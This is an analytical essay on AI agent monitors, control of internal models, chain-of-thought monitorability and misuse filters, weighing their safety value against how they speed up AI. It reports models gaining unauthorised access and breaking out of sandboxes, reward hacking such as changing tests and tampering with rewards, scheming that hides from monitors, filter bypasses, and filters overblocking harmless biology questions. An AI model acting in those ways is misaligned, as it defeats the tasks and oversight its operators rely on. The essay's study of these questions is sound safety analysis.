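OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands. A separate agent reviews any request to act outside the sandbox, such as by using the network. This reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, weighs what the user wanted against how much harm the action could do.

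In an illustration OpenAI based on its own use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox and the other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713. Codex finds a safer alternative for four of the seven rejected actions and asks the user about the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted somebody. OpenAI says sessions in Auto-review stop for human approval about 200 times less often.

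In tests on artificial cases, Auto-review rejected 90.3% of overreaching actions. The figure in Anthropic's March test was 83%, but that test used real cases, which may have been harder, so the two results don't show which monitor is better. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review and that it shouldn't be treated as a guarantee of security.

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection, because a model's decisions are never fully predictable. He wanted a sandbox by default, with fixed limits on files and network connections. Codex's sandbox has such limits, which meets part of his objection, but a model still decides when the agent may go beyond them.

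Anthropic commissioned the only direct comparison, from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. The result shows little about auto mode, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models with no monitor. The OpenAI figures are better evidence that a monitor helps. Without Auto-review, 19.03% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, so Auto-review seems to have prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

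### Whether monitoring makes people faster

A monitor doesn't change the agent's model, so it doesn't affect the model's ability, but it can make the product more useful. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans shipped about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Vorwerck adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

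Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, and stopped charging subscribers for the monitor's computation. In October it announced the same default for most other Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan in the terminal and the editor VS Code. Anthropic probably thinks the monitor helps sell its products, since it pays for the monitor and provides it by default.

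The 25% doesn't show that auto mode caused the extra work. Until August, people had to choose auto mode, and those who did probably differed from the rest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Suppose there are equal numbers of new and experienced developers, and 20% of the new ones and 40% of the experienced ones choose auto mode. Suppose also that new developers ship four changes a week and experienced ones eight, whatever mode they use. Auto mode users would then average 6.67 changes a week and everyone else 5.71, a 17% difference that auto mode did not cause.

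These numbers are invented, and experience is only one possible difference. People may also choose auto mode for long, well-defined tasks that an agent can do alone, and keep manual approval for delicate work that produces few changes. Anthropic could get much closer to the true effect by comparing the same customers before and after the default changed. Enterprise customers got the new default later than Team customers, so they could have been a comparison group for some weeks.

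The best outside evidence of this kind is a study by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, of what happened when the coding tool Cursor made its agent the default way of working. Cursor reports that companies merged 39% more pull requests afterwards, and LeadDev, a publication for software managers, adds that the share of changes needing reversal or repair did not rise. This shows that a change of default can have a large effect on output. But the change was larger than the introduction of auto mode, because Cursor's users were getting an agent that wrote code for them, while users of auto mode already had one and only stopped approving its actions.

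Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* looks more directly at agents working alone, using records of Claude Code sessions at the firm's customers. A turn is a stretch of work between two inputs from the user. Turns in the longest 0.1% produced about 20 times as many commits (saved changes to the code) as turns in the shortest 90%, and 11 times as many merged pull requests. They probably produced less per minute, though, because they lasted more than an hour and a half and the typical turn lasted about a minute. Their benefit to a developer is that they need little attention. In 83% of them, the user was active for no more than 30% of the time. Jellyfish could not tell whether light supervision raised output or whether people supervised lightly when the task was easy to hand over.

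Yan's participants spent an average of 120 seconds on decisions when a model screened requests, about 15% less than the 142 seconds spent by people who approved everything. The sessions lasted only minutes, and the saving could be larger when agents run for hours.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. According to MIT Sloan's summary of Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), AI tools raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. If the same happens with auto mode, a 25% rise in pull requests could mean a much smaller rise in finished products.

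Whether a monitor saves users time also depends on what they would have done without it. Someone who used to approve each command saves time with auto mode. But a quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks turned off, and for those users a monitor adds protection and makes the agent slightly slower. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review gives up some speed compared with full access. The net speedup comes from people who would have kept approving commands by hand, and nobody has published what share of new auto mode users they are.

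Cautious users have been holding AI agents back. According to Anthropic, the very longest turns in Claude Code nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jump when a new model came out. The company concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". A monitor that people trust can let them use more of what existing models can already do.

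Some of the work that these monitors let agents do is AI development. At Nuro, a company that develops self-driving technology, agents in auto mode work overnight to improve the scores of its driving system. One ran from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. An engineer there told Vorwerck that only auto mode makes this possible, but he had already built a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and passed the sensitive ones to a person. Christiano said somebody else would have developed RLHF. That claim looks stronger for monitors of this kind, since a customer had a prototype before Anthropic released auto mode.

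### How much of the protection concerns severe risk

In its March article, Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous. The agent may try to help but go further than the user wants, make an honest mistake about what a command will affect, follow instructions from a prompt injection, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic tuned the monitor for overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both. It wrote of models with their own goals, "We don't currently see this in practice".

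The harms the company measured are also mostly everyday ones. The highest score on its ten-point scale is for irreversible damage to a whole business, such as a leak of all its source code. That could ruin the business, but it is much less severe than the catastrophes that make people want to slow AI down.

Anthropic argues that the monitor has a wider benefit because it blocks a forbidden action whatever the agent's reason for it. The monitor's rules forbid an agent to turn off logging, search for passwords it wasn't given or change its own permissions. A model that wanted to escape its operators' control might do all of these things. The monitor ignores the agent's explanations, so a model could not get an action approved just by giving an innocent reason for it.

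The error rates, though, come mainly from agents that were not trying to deceive anyone. An overeager agent has no reason to disguise a command, and it usually looks for a safer alternative when the monitor blocks it. A model with its own goal would have reason to disguise its commands and avoid safer alternatives, so the 17% miss rate could be much too low for such a model. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model hides its intentions, because harmful requests may look harmless and the reviewer never sees what happens inside the sandbox. They recommend adding other kinds of monitoring, including monitoring of the model's reasoning.

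Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, tested harder cases by inserting artificial attacks, some meant to represent threats to safety, into records of real coding sessions. The monitor's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo designed the attacks to be more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% doesn't predict the miss rate in ordinary use. The drop does show that a company can make a commercial monitor better at catching deliberate harm when someone supplies examples.

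Action monitors do little to prevent misuse. They judge an agent's actions largely by what the user asked for, and a criminal who tells an agent to attack someone else's computers has authorised the attack. Misuse classifiers and the model's own refusals have to stop such requests. For severe risks, action monitors are probably more relevant inside AI companies, where agents have access to the models themselves.

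### Hobbhahn's case for selling safety

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, thinks monitors sold to ordinary customers will also help with far more advanced AI. In *The case for AGI safety products*, he argues for businesses whose products make money and meaningfully reduce the risks of AGI, and he considers monitoring the most obvious candidate. He uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do safety research projects that would take an expert at least six months.

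Hobbhahn's argument depends on monitoring methods transferring from present systems to future ones and from common problems to rare ones. He expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current models, so tools for monitoring today's agents will still work with some adjustment. Even if people can no longer read a model's reasoning, he thinks the model will go on using code and ordinary language to deal with other systems for longer, and a monitor can read those. Businesses want to stop agents from leaking private data, while safety researchers want to stop them from secretly working against their operators. He believes a monitor well calibrated for the first problem would be easy to adapt to the second. The common problem also provides far more examples to learn from, and a business with many customers sees failures that a research group would never come across.

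Hobbhahn doesn't think ordinary companies would do this work as well. A business that cares only about profit responds to accidents after they happen, and some of the accidents he worries about would be too serious to learn from. He also thinks the market could be very large, because computer security is worth about 5–10% of the computer industry.

Auto mode supports Hobbhahn's argument about demand. Customers wanted a monitor badly enough to build their own, and two of the leading AI companies released one within about a month of each other. His argument about transfer is much less secure, and he says nearly everything depends on it. He writes that anyone who thinks safety requires mainly progress in theory should not be convinced. He admits that even for monitoring, the idea has "not yet been verified in practice".

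Hobbhahn also fears that a safety company could get "pulled sideways" by its customers. A company that starts with safety monitors may find that customers will pay more to learn where their agents perform badly, and move its staff to that work. Another may start with safety tests and end up selling environments for reinforcement learning. Both shifts would help developers make AI more capable. The environments would do so through training, and the monitors' findings could too if developers trained on them. He is personally concerned about motivated reasoning, because there is some argument that almost any decision favouring profit over safety will help safety in the long run.

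He has a direct interest in the question. Apollo is building products to monitor and control coding agents, and he published the argument alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. His interest is a reason to want better evidence, though his list of ways such a company could go wrong is more detailed than most critics' would be.

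One commenter described the same opportunity as a "negative alignment tax", meaning safety work that companies have a reason to invest in because it improves their products. If Hobbhahn is right about transfer, faster adoption may be worth accepting to get monitors that later catch a dangerous model. If he is wrong, customers will only have a product that prevents everyday accidents and lets agents do more work with less human attention.

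Apollo's tests of auto mode come close to checking this. After Anthropic used one set of attacks to improve the monitor, it also caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed in a second set that Anthropic had never seen. But the same testers designed both sets, and Hobbhahn's argument requires the improvement to carry over from customers' accidents to deliberate sabotage by a more capable model. Apollo or Anthropic could test part of that now by using only ordinary accidents to improve a monitor, then measuring how many deliberate attacks it catches.

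## Overseeing untrusted models inside AI companies

AI companies also use agents to build the next generation of AI, and these agents sometimes run on models stronger than any the company sells. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described Model 2, an internal Anthropic model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's best model at the time. Outside customers could not misuse Model 2, but it could still do serious harm inside the company. The harms Anthropic considers include undermining safety research and poisoning the training data of future models, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi.

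A control protocol is meant to get useful work from a model like this before anyone has shown that it is safe. In trusted monitoring, a weaker model reviews the stronger model's work and blocks anything suspicious or passes it to a person. The company relies on the weaker model because it judges that model unable or unlikely to work against the company. Weaker models are also cheaper to run, but they may miss more. The non-profit evaluator METR compared agents and monitors of different strengths, and its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) suggests using such results to work out how cheaply a company can protect itself. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitors generally did better when they were larger or reasoned for longer, so a company can get more protection by using more computation.

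Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 lists automatic reviews of past Claude Code sessions and checks on pull requests. By August, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), the company was also running its most autonomous internal agents in sandboxes or under the classifiers used in auto mode. As with auto mode for customers, these measures have almost no effect on the models' abilities. The larger question is what the company does with its models once it can monitor them.

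### How oversight could speed up research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests how much may depend on internal models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, and the models responsible were unreleased.

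Employees using the most capable of these models said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The rate of progress increased far less. Informal self-reports may exaggerate, and research also depends on things a faster worker cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

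If a company would use such models only with oversight, the permission effect could be large. As an invented example, suppose the company has 100 units of computation for research agents, with which its current model produces 100 units of research. A new model would produce 30% more from the same computation, but nobody has shown that it is safe. Reviewing the new model's work takes 5% of the computation.

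| Arrangement | Computation left for research | Research per unit | Total research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, no review | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |
| New model, no review | 100 | 1.3 | 130 |
| New model with review | 95 | 1.3 | 123.5 |

Review lowers research output by 6.5 units compared with using the new model unreviewed. But if the company would otherwise have kept the current model, using the new one with review raises output by 23.5%. A less capable new model would still raise output, though by less, if it increased output per unit by more than about 5.3% (1/0.95 − 1). Some of the extra research would go into building a stronger model, which could raise output again.

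### Whether the company would have used the model anyway

Defenders of control research can reply that the company would have used the new model anyway. In that case, oversight adds protection and slightly slows research, from 130 units to 123.5.

The answer need not be all or nothing. Let p be the chance that the company would have used the new model without review. If review is not available, expected output is 100 + 30p. Introducing review changes it by

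123.5 − (100 + 30p) = 23.5 − 30p

This is positive when p is below about 78%, so review speeds up research unless the company was already quite likely to go ahead.

The danger from the new model also depends on p. Suppose using it without review carries a 10 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident, and review reduces this to 2 in 1,000. If review were unavailable, the expected chance of an accident would be 10p in 1,000, so review makes an accident with this model less likely only if p is above 20%. If p is between 20% and 78%, review both reduces the immediate danger and speeds up research. Someone who thinks faster AI progress is very harmful could still oppose review, using Christiano's method of subtracting the harm of acceleration from the gain in safety.

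There is good evidence that companies often use AI models internally without adequate oversight. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, where agents were already doing significant engineering work. The companies' monitors caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and were not fully reliable. Anthropic extended its reviews to most other internal use of frontier agents only in August 2026, so much of that use came before the monitoring. Competition also discourages companies from leaving a strong model idle. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

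The clearest evidence of a permission effect comes from training. Companies teach models to work as agents using reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It then paused the higher-risk environments for models it had not yet released. It spent several weeks building a classifier to detect escape attempts, and resumed most of the training once the classifier was in place. Some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand, and others until a better version of the classifier was ready.

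The monitor let Anthropic resume training that it had stopped, and that training makes models more capable. But Anthropic had run such environments without the classifier until the incidents, and it might eventually have restarted them with some other precaution. If so, the permission effect lasted only weeks or months, though it could still be substantial if progress is as fast as METR found. The episode also suggests that p falls when a company becomes more cautious. Oversight mostly adds protection at a company that would have taken the risk anyway, and its permission effect is largest at one that would have waited.

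Anthropic's formal case for using its models also relies partly on oversight. According to thezvi, the company argues that a model would have to think at length about a catastrophic plan and would probably be caught at least once. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice, given how long it took to discover that models in its tests had internet access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Neither assessment shows whether Anthropic would have used Model 2 without monitors.

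### When a monitor's findings improve training

A model sometimes earns a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to fix a program may change the tests so that the broken program passes. If nobody notices, training rewards the cheating and makes it more likely. Developers can use a monitor that catches the cheating to find which tasks to repair, or to withhold the reward.

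In April 2026, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the active environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings, and put them back only after fixing them. Two months earlier, it had discarded three days of training of a model called Mythos Preview after the model started writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive caveats to get a reward meant for honesty.

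Such repairs are likely to improve the product, because customers want programs that work, and computation spent teaching a model to fool tests doesn't help it write them. Checking for cheating can separate real solutions from fake ones, which a misuse classifier doesn't do. This training effect is therefore closer to that of RLHF than anything a weapons filter is likely to produce, though nobody has published a measurement of its size.

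There is also a strong safety reason for the repairs. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that its reviews had found to be open to reward hacking. In simulated tests, some based partly on the Hugging Face incident involving OpenAI's models, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations. Because the experiment used a much higher concentration of flawed tasks than ordinary training, it shows what reward hacking can do to a model, but not how much harm the ordinary share of flawed tasks would have caused.

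Checking the environments takes staff time as well as computation. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, and people had to judge every flagged one. They sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, which left flawed tasks in training for longer. A month without changes may have slowed the company's research, but better tasks probably sped it up later. Developers would have commercial reasons to do some of this work even if they did not care about catastrophic risk.

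Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can teach it to hide bad behaviour rather than avoid it. Anthropic modified the classifier it added to training in August so that it would not reward the model for evading detection.

### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Modern models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads it may discover why an agent did something as well as what it did. OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

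*Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the paper behind OpenAI's published results, introduced 13 tests of monitorability with 24 environments. Some tests change the agent's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the agent took. A third group checks whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as cheating on a programming task.

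The researchers' score, called g-mean², multiplies a monitor's accuracy on cases that have the property by its accuracy on cases that don't. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. In almost every setting, monitors did much better when they could read the agent's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and final answers. Longer reasoning also made agents easier to monitor.

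OpenAI then studied what a company might have to give up to make its models easier to monitor. It trained models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, gave them the same reinforcement learning tasks, and tested each with different amounts of reasoning. A larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations, where a monitor that reads the text cannot detect it. A smaller model can often match a larger one by reasoning for longer, and it is then easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for what a company gives up by choosing the smaller model.

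Suppose the larger model uses ten units of computation per token and scores 70% on a test after 1,000 tokens of reasoning, for a total of 10,000 units. The smaller model uses one unit per token and needs 15,000 tokens to reach 70%. The company then uses 50% more computation to get the same score with more readable reasoning. With 15,000 units, the larger model might have scored 72%, so the monitorability tax is two percentage points. These figures are invented, but OpenAI did find that accepting a small loss of ability could make a model much easier to monitor.

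OpenAI trained each model only once, and one model was noticeably off the trend. The ability tests covered mathematics, science and coding, the same subjects as the training, so the tax could differ in other subjects. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which may matter more to a customer than the cost of computation. In cheaper preliminary experiments, OpenAI asked an agent follow-up questions after it answered and gave the monitor the agent's reasoning about them. This improved monitoring, especially when the agent had originally reasoned little, and a company would need the extra computation only for the cases it wanted to inspect.

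Companies currently give up little by keeping reasoning readable, because their models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. METR found that the most capable model at each of the four companies could not carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that models also struggle to control what they write in their reasoning, which makes the text more useful as evidence.

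The tax could become much higher if somebody built a more efficient model that did its long reasoning in activations, because a company that insisted on readable reasoning would have to do without that design. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists such hidden reasoning among several threats to monitorability and identifies badly specified rewards as another. OpenAI saw no material decline in monitorability over two of its large reinforcement learning runs but did not rule one out at larger scales. If poor rewards are a cause, repairing flawed training tasks may also help keep reasoning readable.

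Companies can also make a model's reasoning less readable by accident. Anthropic tries not to train directly on the chain of thought, but discovered in spring 2026 that some training runs had done so because of faulty settings. It added technical checks during the April rebuild. OpenAI has begun to include monitorability scores in the documents that accompany its models, and has added them retrospectively for models back to o3. Regular scores could help outsiders notice if a company started to sacrifice readable reasoning for speed.

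### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Limiting how a company uses a new model slows research more directly than monitoring it does. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies had to improve capabilities more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed a speed limit on AI that improves itself. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

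In the invented example, suppose the company finishes a new model every six weeks, roughly the interval between Anthropic's recent internal models. It uses the older model for the first 14 days and the new one, without review, for the other 28. Average research output is then

(14 × 100 + 28 × 130) / 42 = 120

The two-week wait removes a third of the new model's benefit. If the company would have used the model anyway, the wait still slows research, whereas review has its largest effect on safety and little effect on speed. A company could do both by running safety tests during the two weeks and then monitoring the model once capabilities research begins.

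Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate the effect of the 14-day wait. If the wait applied throughout the period of rapid AI improvement, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of AI research and about four weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. The forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks even the longer wait would be too short on its own. But he expects the 14-day wait to matter more than Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next pretraining run, which he estimates would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

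Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the public cannot tell whether Anthropic keeps to the rule. METR's evaluators, to whom Anthropic has given access to its internal work, might be able to check, but the redactions in METR's November assessment show that they may not be free to publish the evidence. The article also points out that alignment and security research is exempt, and that Anthropic decides what counts. For example, engineers could use a new model on its first day to repair training tasks that reward cheating. They could reasonably call this safety research, even though the repaired tasks would also make the next model more capable.

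## Safeguards that make a model's release possible

In 2026 Anthropic made the release of its strongest models depend on misuse classifiers. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend important software, under Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June it made a successor generally available with a new set of filters. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguard sufficient.

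### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released the successor in two forms with the same parameters. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters, while Claude Fable 5 went to everyone, with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of advanced AI models. When a filter detects one of these subjects in Anthropic's own apps, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable get a refusal for such requests unless they have set up this fallback.

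An answer from Opus is less annoying than a refusal, which made it easier for Anthropic to use very broad filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked" so that people in other fields could use it. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and risks, gives the same reason for the breadth of the other new filters.

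At launch, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that in the other sessions Fable performed about as well as Mythos 5. As with Anthropic's earlier filters, the mistakes mostly affected scientists, and biologists could hardly use the new model. In The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'*, Mike Famulare, who models diseases at the Gates Foundation, complained that Fable switched to Opus at the start of nearly every session on his account, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" An anonymous tester, seconds0, found that the filter blocked 43 of 120 harmless academic questions. That rate depends heavily on the choice of questions and doesn't apply to ordinary use, but it is consistent with the complaints.

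### The withdrawal and return

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), officials had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's filters and obtained several software vulnerabilities and code to exploit one.

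Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but wrongly flags routine programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*.

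The new classifier may have prevented little harm. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same exploit, so the technique had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but government testers also judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extremely strong. The classifier still helped to restore all of Fable's sales after 19 days without any, so a safeguard that adds little protection can have a large permission effect.

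### Fewer false positives, then a pause

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology filter's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology requests fell back to a weaker model about 85% less often. If the requests were otherwise similar, then for every request the new filter still stopped, the old one had also stopped nearly six that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer (0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7).

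Fable could now answer many more everyday health questions and help more with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. The company checked that the new filter still generally caught dangerous requests, but gave no figure for how many more it missed.

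False positives also cost Anthropic business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could see roughly 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity per session. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users had wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Some users also paid for false positives, because as of September Anthropic charged for requests that its filters on biology, distillation and AI development stopped before any answer appeared, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The company did so to discourage organised attacks on the filters, and said these filters had the fewest false positives.

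In November Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, Amodei wrote in an essay quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. In the same essay, he announced a separate six-week postponement of pretraining.

Amodei described such delays as costly. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The essay contained so much other news that the rise can't show what investors thought of the pause. Nolan also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. If work on a filter takes staff away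 from training, meeting a strict release standard can itself slow AI down a little.

### What a filter is worth when the release depends on it

Most customers get nothing from Fable's filters, but the filters are very valuable to Anthropic because the company earns more when people use its best model. Fable cost twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

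Suppose customers move work from Opus to Fable that used to cost them $1 million, and they use the same number of tokens. If the filters send 5% of the work back to Opus, the customers pay

0.95 × $2 million + 0.05 × $1 million = $1.95 million

Without filters they would have paid $2 million, so the filters reduce income by $50,000. But if the company would not have released Fable without the filters, the whole $950,000 increase is due to them. Profit would rise by less, because a larger model costs more to run and Fable often needs fewer tokens for the same task. New customers could make the gain larger.

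Unlike RLHF, Fable's filters make some answers worse, so their product effect is negative. Their commercial value comes from the permission effect, which includes everything customers can do with the stronger model. For example, the payments company Stripe reported that Fable made a change throughout a 50-million-line program in one day, work that would have taken a team more than two months by hand.

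### When wider release cancels the protection

A filter makes each attempt at misuse less likely to succeed, but releasing the model gives more people the chance to try. Let f be the share of otherwise successful attempts that the filter stops, and let m be the number of times by which release multiplies attempts. Compared with limited use of the model without a filter, the amount of successful misuse changes by a factor of

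m × (1 − f)

If release multiplies misuse attempts by m and a filter stops a fraction f of them, successful misuse stays the same when m = 1/(1 − f). A filter that stops 90% of attempts therefore offsets a tenfold increase, one that stops 95% offsets a twentyfold increase, and one that stops 99% offsets a hundredfold increase.

In the earlier invented example, a classifier that blocked 90% of harmful answers let a company expand from 10,000 approved testers to a million users. Misuse would fall only if the new users attempted it less than one-eleventh as often as the testers did. They would probably attempt it more often, because the company knew and had approved the testers, so total misuse would rise even though the filter worked as intended.

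The formula assumes that everyone has to use the filter after the release. But in Anthropic's June release, the Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 without the cybersecurity filters. Any misuse by those partners would continue, and every public attempt that got past Fable's filters would add to it. Even an excellent filter could not reduce total misuse below what it would be if only the partners had the model.

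It also assumes that the filter keeps stopping the same share of attempts. Someone who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). Attackers can also tell one another what works. But repeated attempts give the developer a chance to notice them and close the account. Anthropic keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

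Finally, the formula counts every success as equally harmful. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so an attack that gets past them may only get an answer to one of those. A filter that stops 95% of attempts could then stop nearly all the serious ones. But the most skilled attackers are the most likely to get through, and they may do the most damage with what they get. Some successes add no harm because the attacker could have got the same help from another model, as Anthropic found with the exploit in the Amazon report.

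### What the company would have done without the filter

Whether a filter increases misuse also depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose a small group of testers succeeds in misusing a model 10 times a month. An unfiltered public release would raise this to 1,000 a month, and a filter that stops 95% would reduce that to 50. If the company releases the model with the filter applied to all users, misuse succeeds 600 times in the first year. The table compares this with three other courses. In the second, the company waits three months for a filter that is equally strong but blocks fewer harmless requests.

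| What the company would otherwise have done | Successful misuses that year | Change due to the filter | Extra months of public use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the model with the testers | 120 | +480 | 12 |
| Released it three months later with a more precise filter | 480 | +120 | 3 |
| Released it at once without a filter | 12,000 | −11,400 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but as with the oversight of internal models, the same filter helps most at a reckless company and can increase misuse at a cautious one. If a company would otherwise either release the model unfiltered, with probability p, or keep it with the testers, the filter reduces expected misuse when

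12,000p + 120(1 − p) > 600

The filter is justified on these grounds whenever p, the chance of an unfiltered release, is above about 4%, because that release would be so much worse than the other outcomes. At 4%, the filter would still speed up the model's public use in the other 96% of cases.

The second row of the table is the closest to Anthropic's own account of Fable. The company said in April that it hoped to offer models of this kind to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and in August that the broad biology filter had saved weeks or months. Fable's filters therefore probably brought forward a release that Anthropic already intended. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that users who complained about being sent to Opus 5% of the time should compare this with being sent there 100% of the time, because Anthropic was never going to offer them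 Mythos without filters.

The first row is realistic too. Axios reported that in August Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, although its employees were already using it heavily. Withholding a model from the public mainly prevents sales and outside use, so a filter that makes release possible speeds up AI less than the amount of new use alone might suggest.

The November pause is the best evidence that Anthropic would not release a stronger model without an adequate filter. It also means that anyone who improves the company's classifiers may bring the next release forward. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei thinks six weeks is a very substantial delay in a race this close. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker filters during the wait, people will get those abilities anyway, and Anthropic's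 caution will prevent less misuse than the table suggests.

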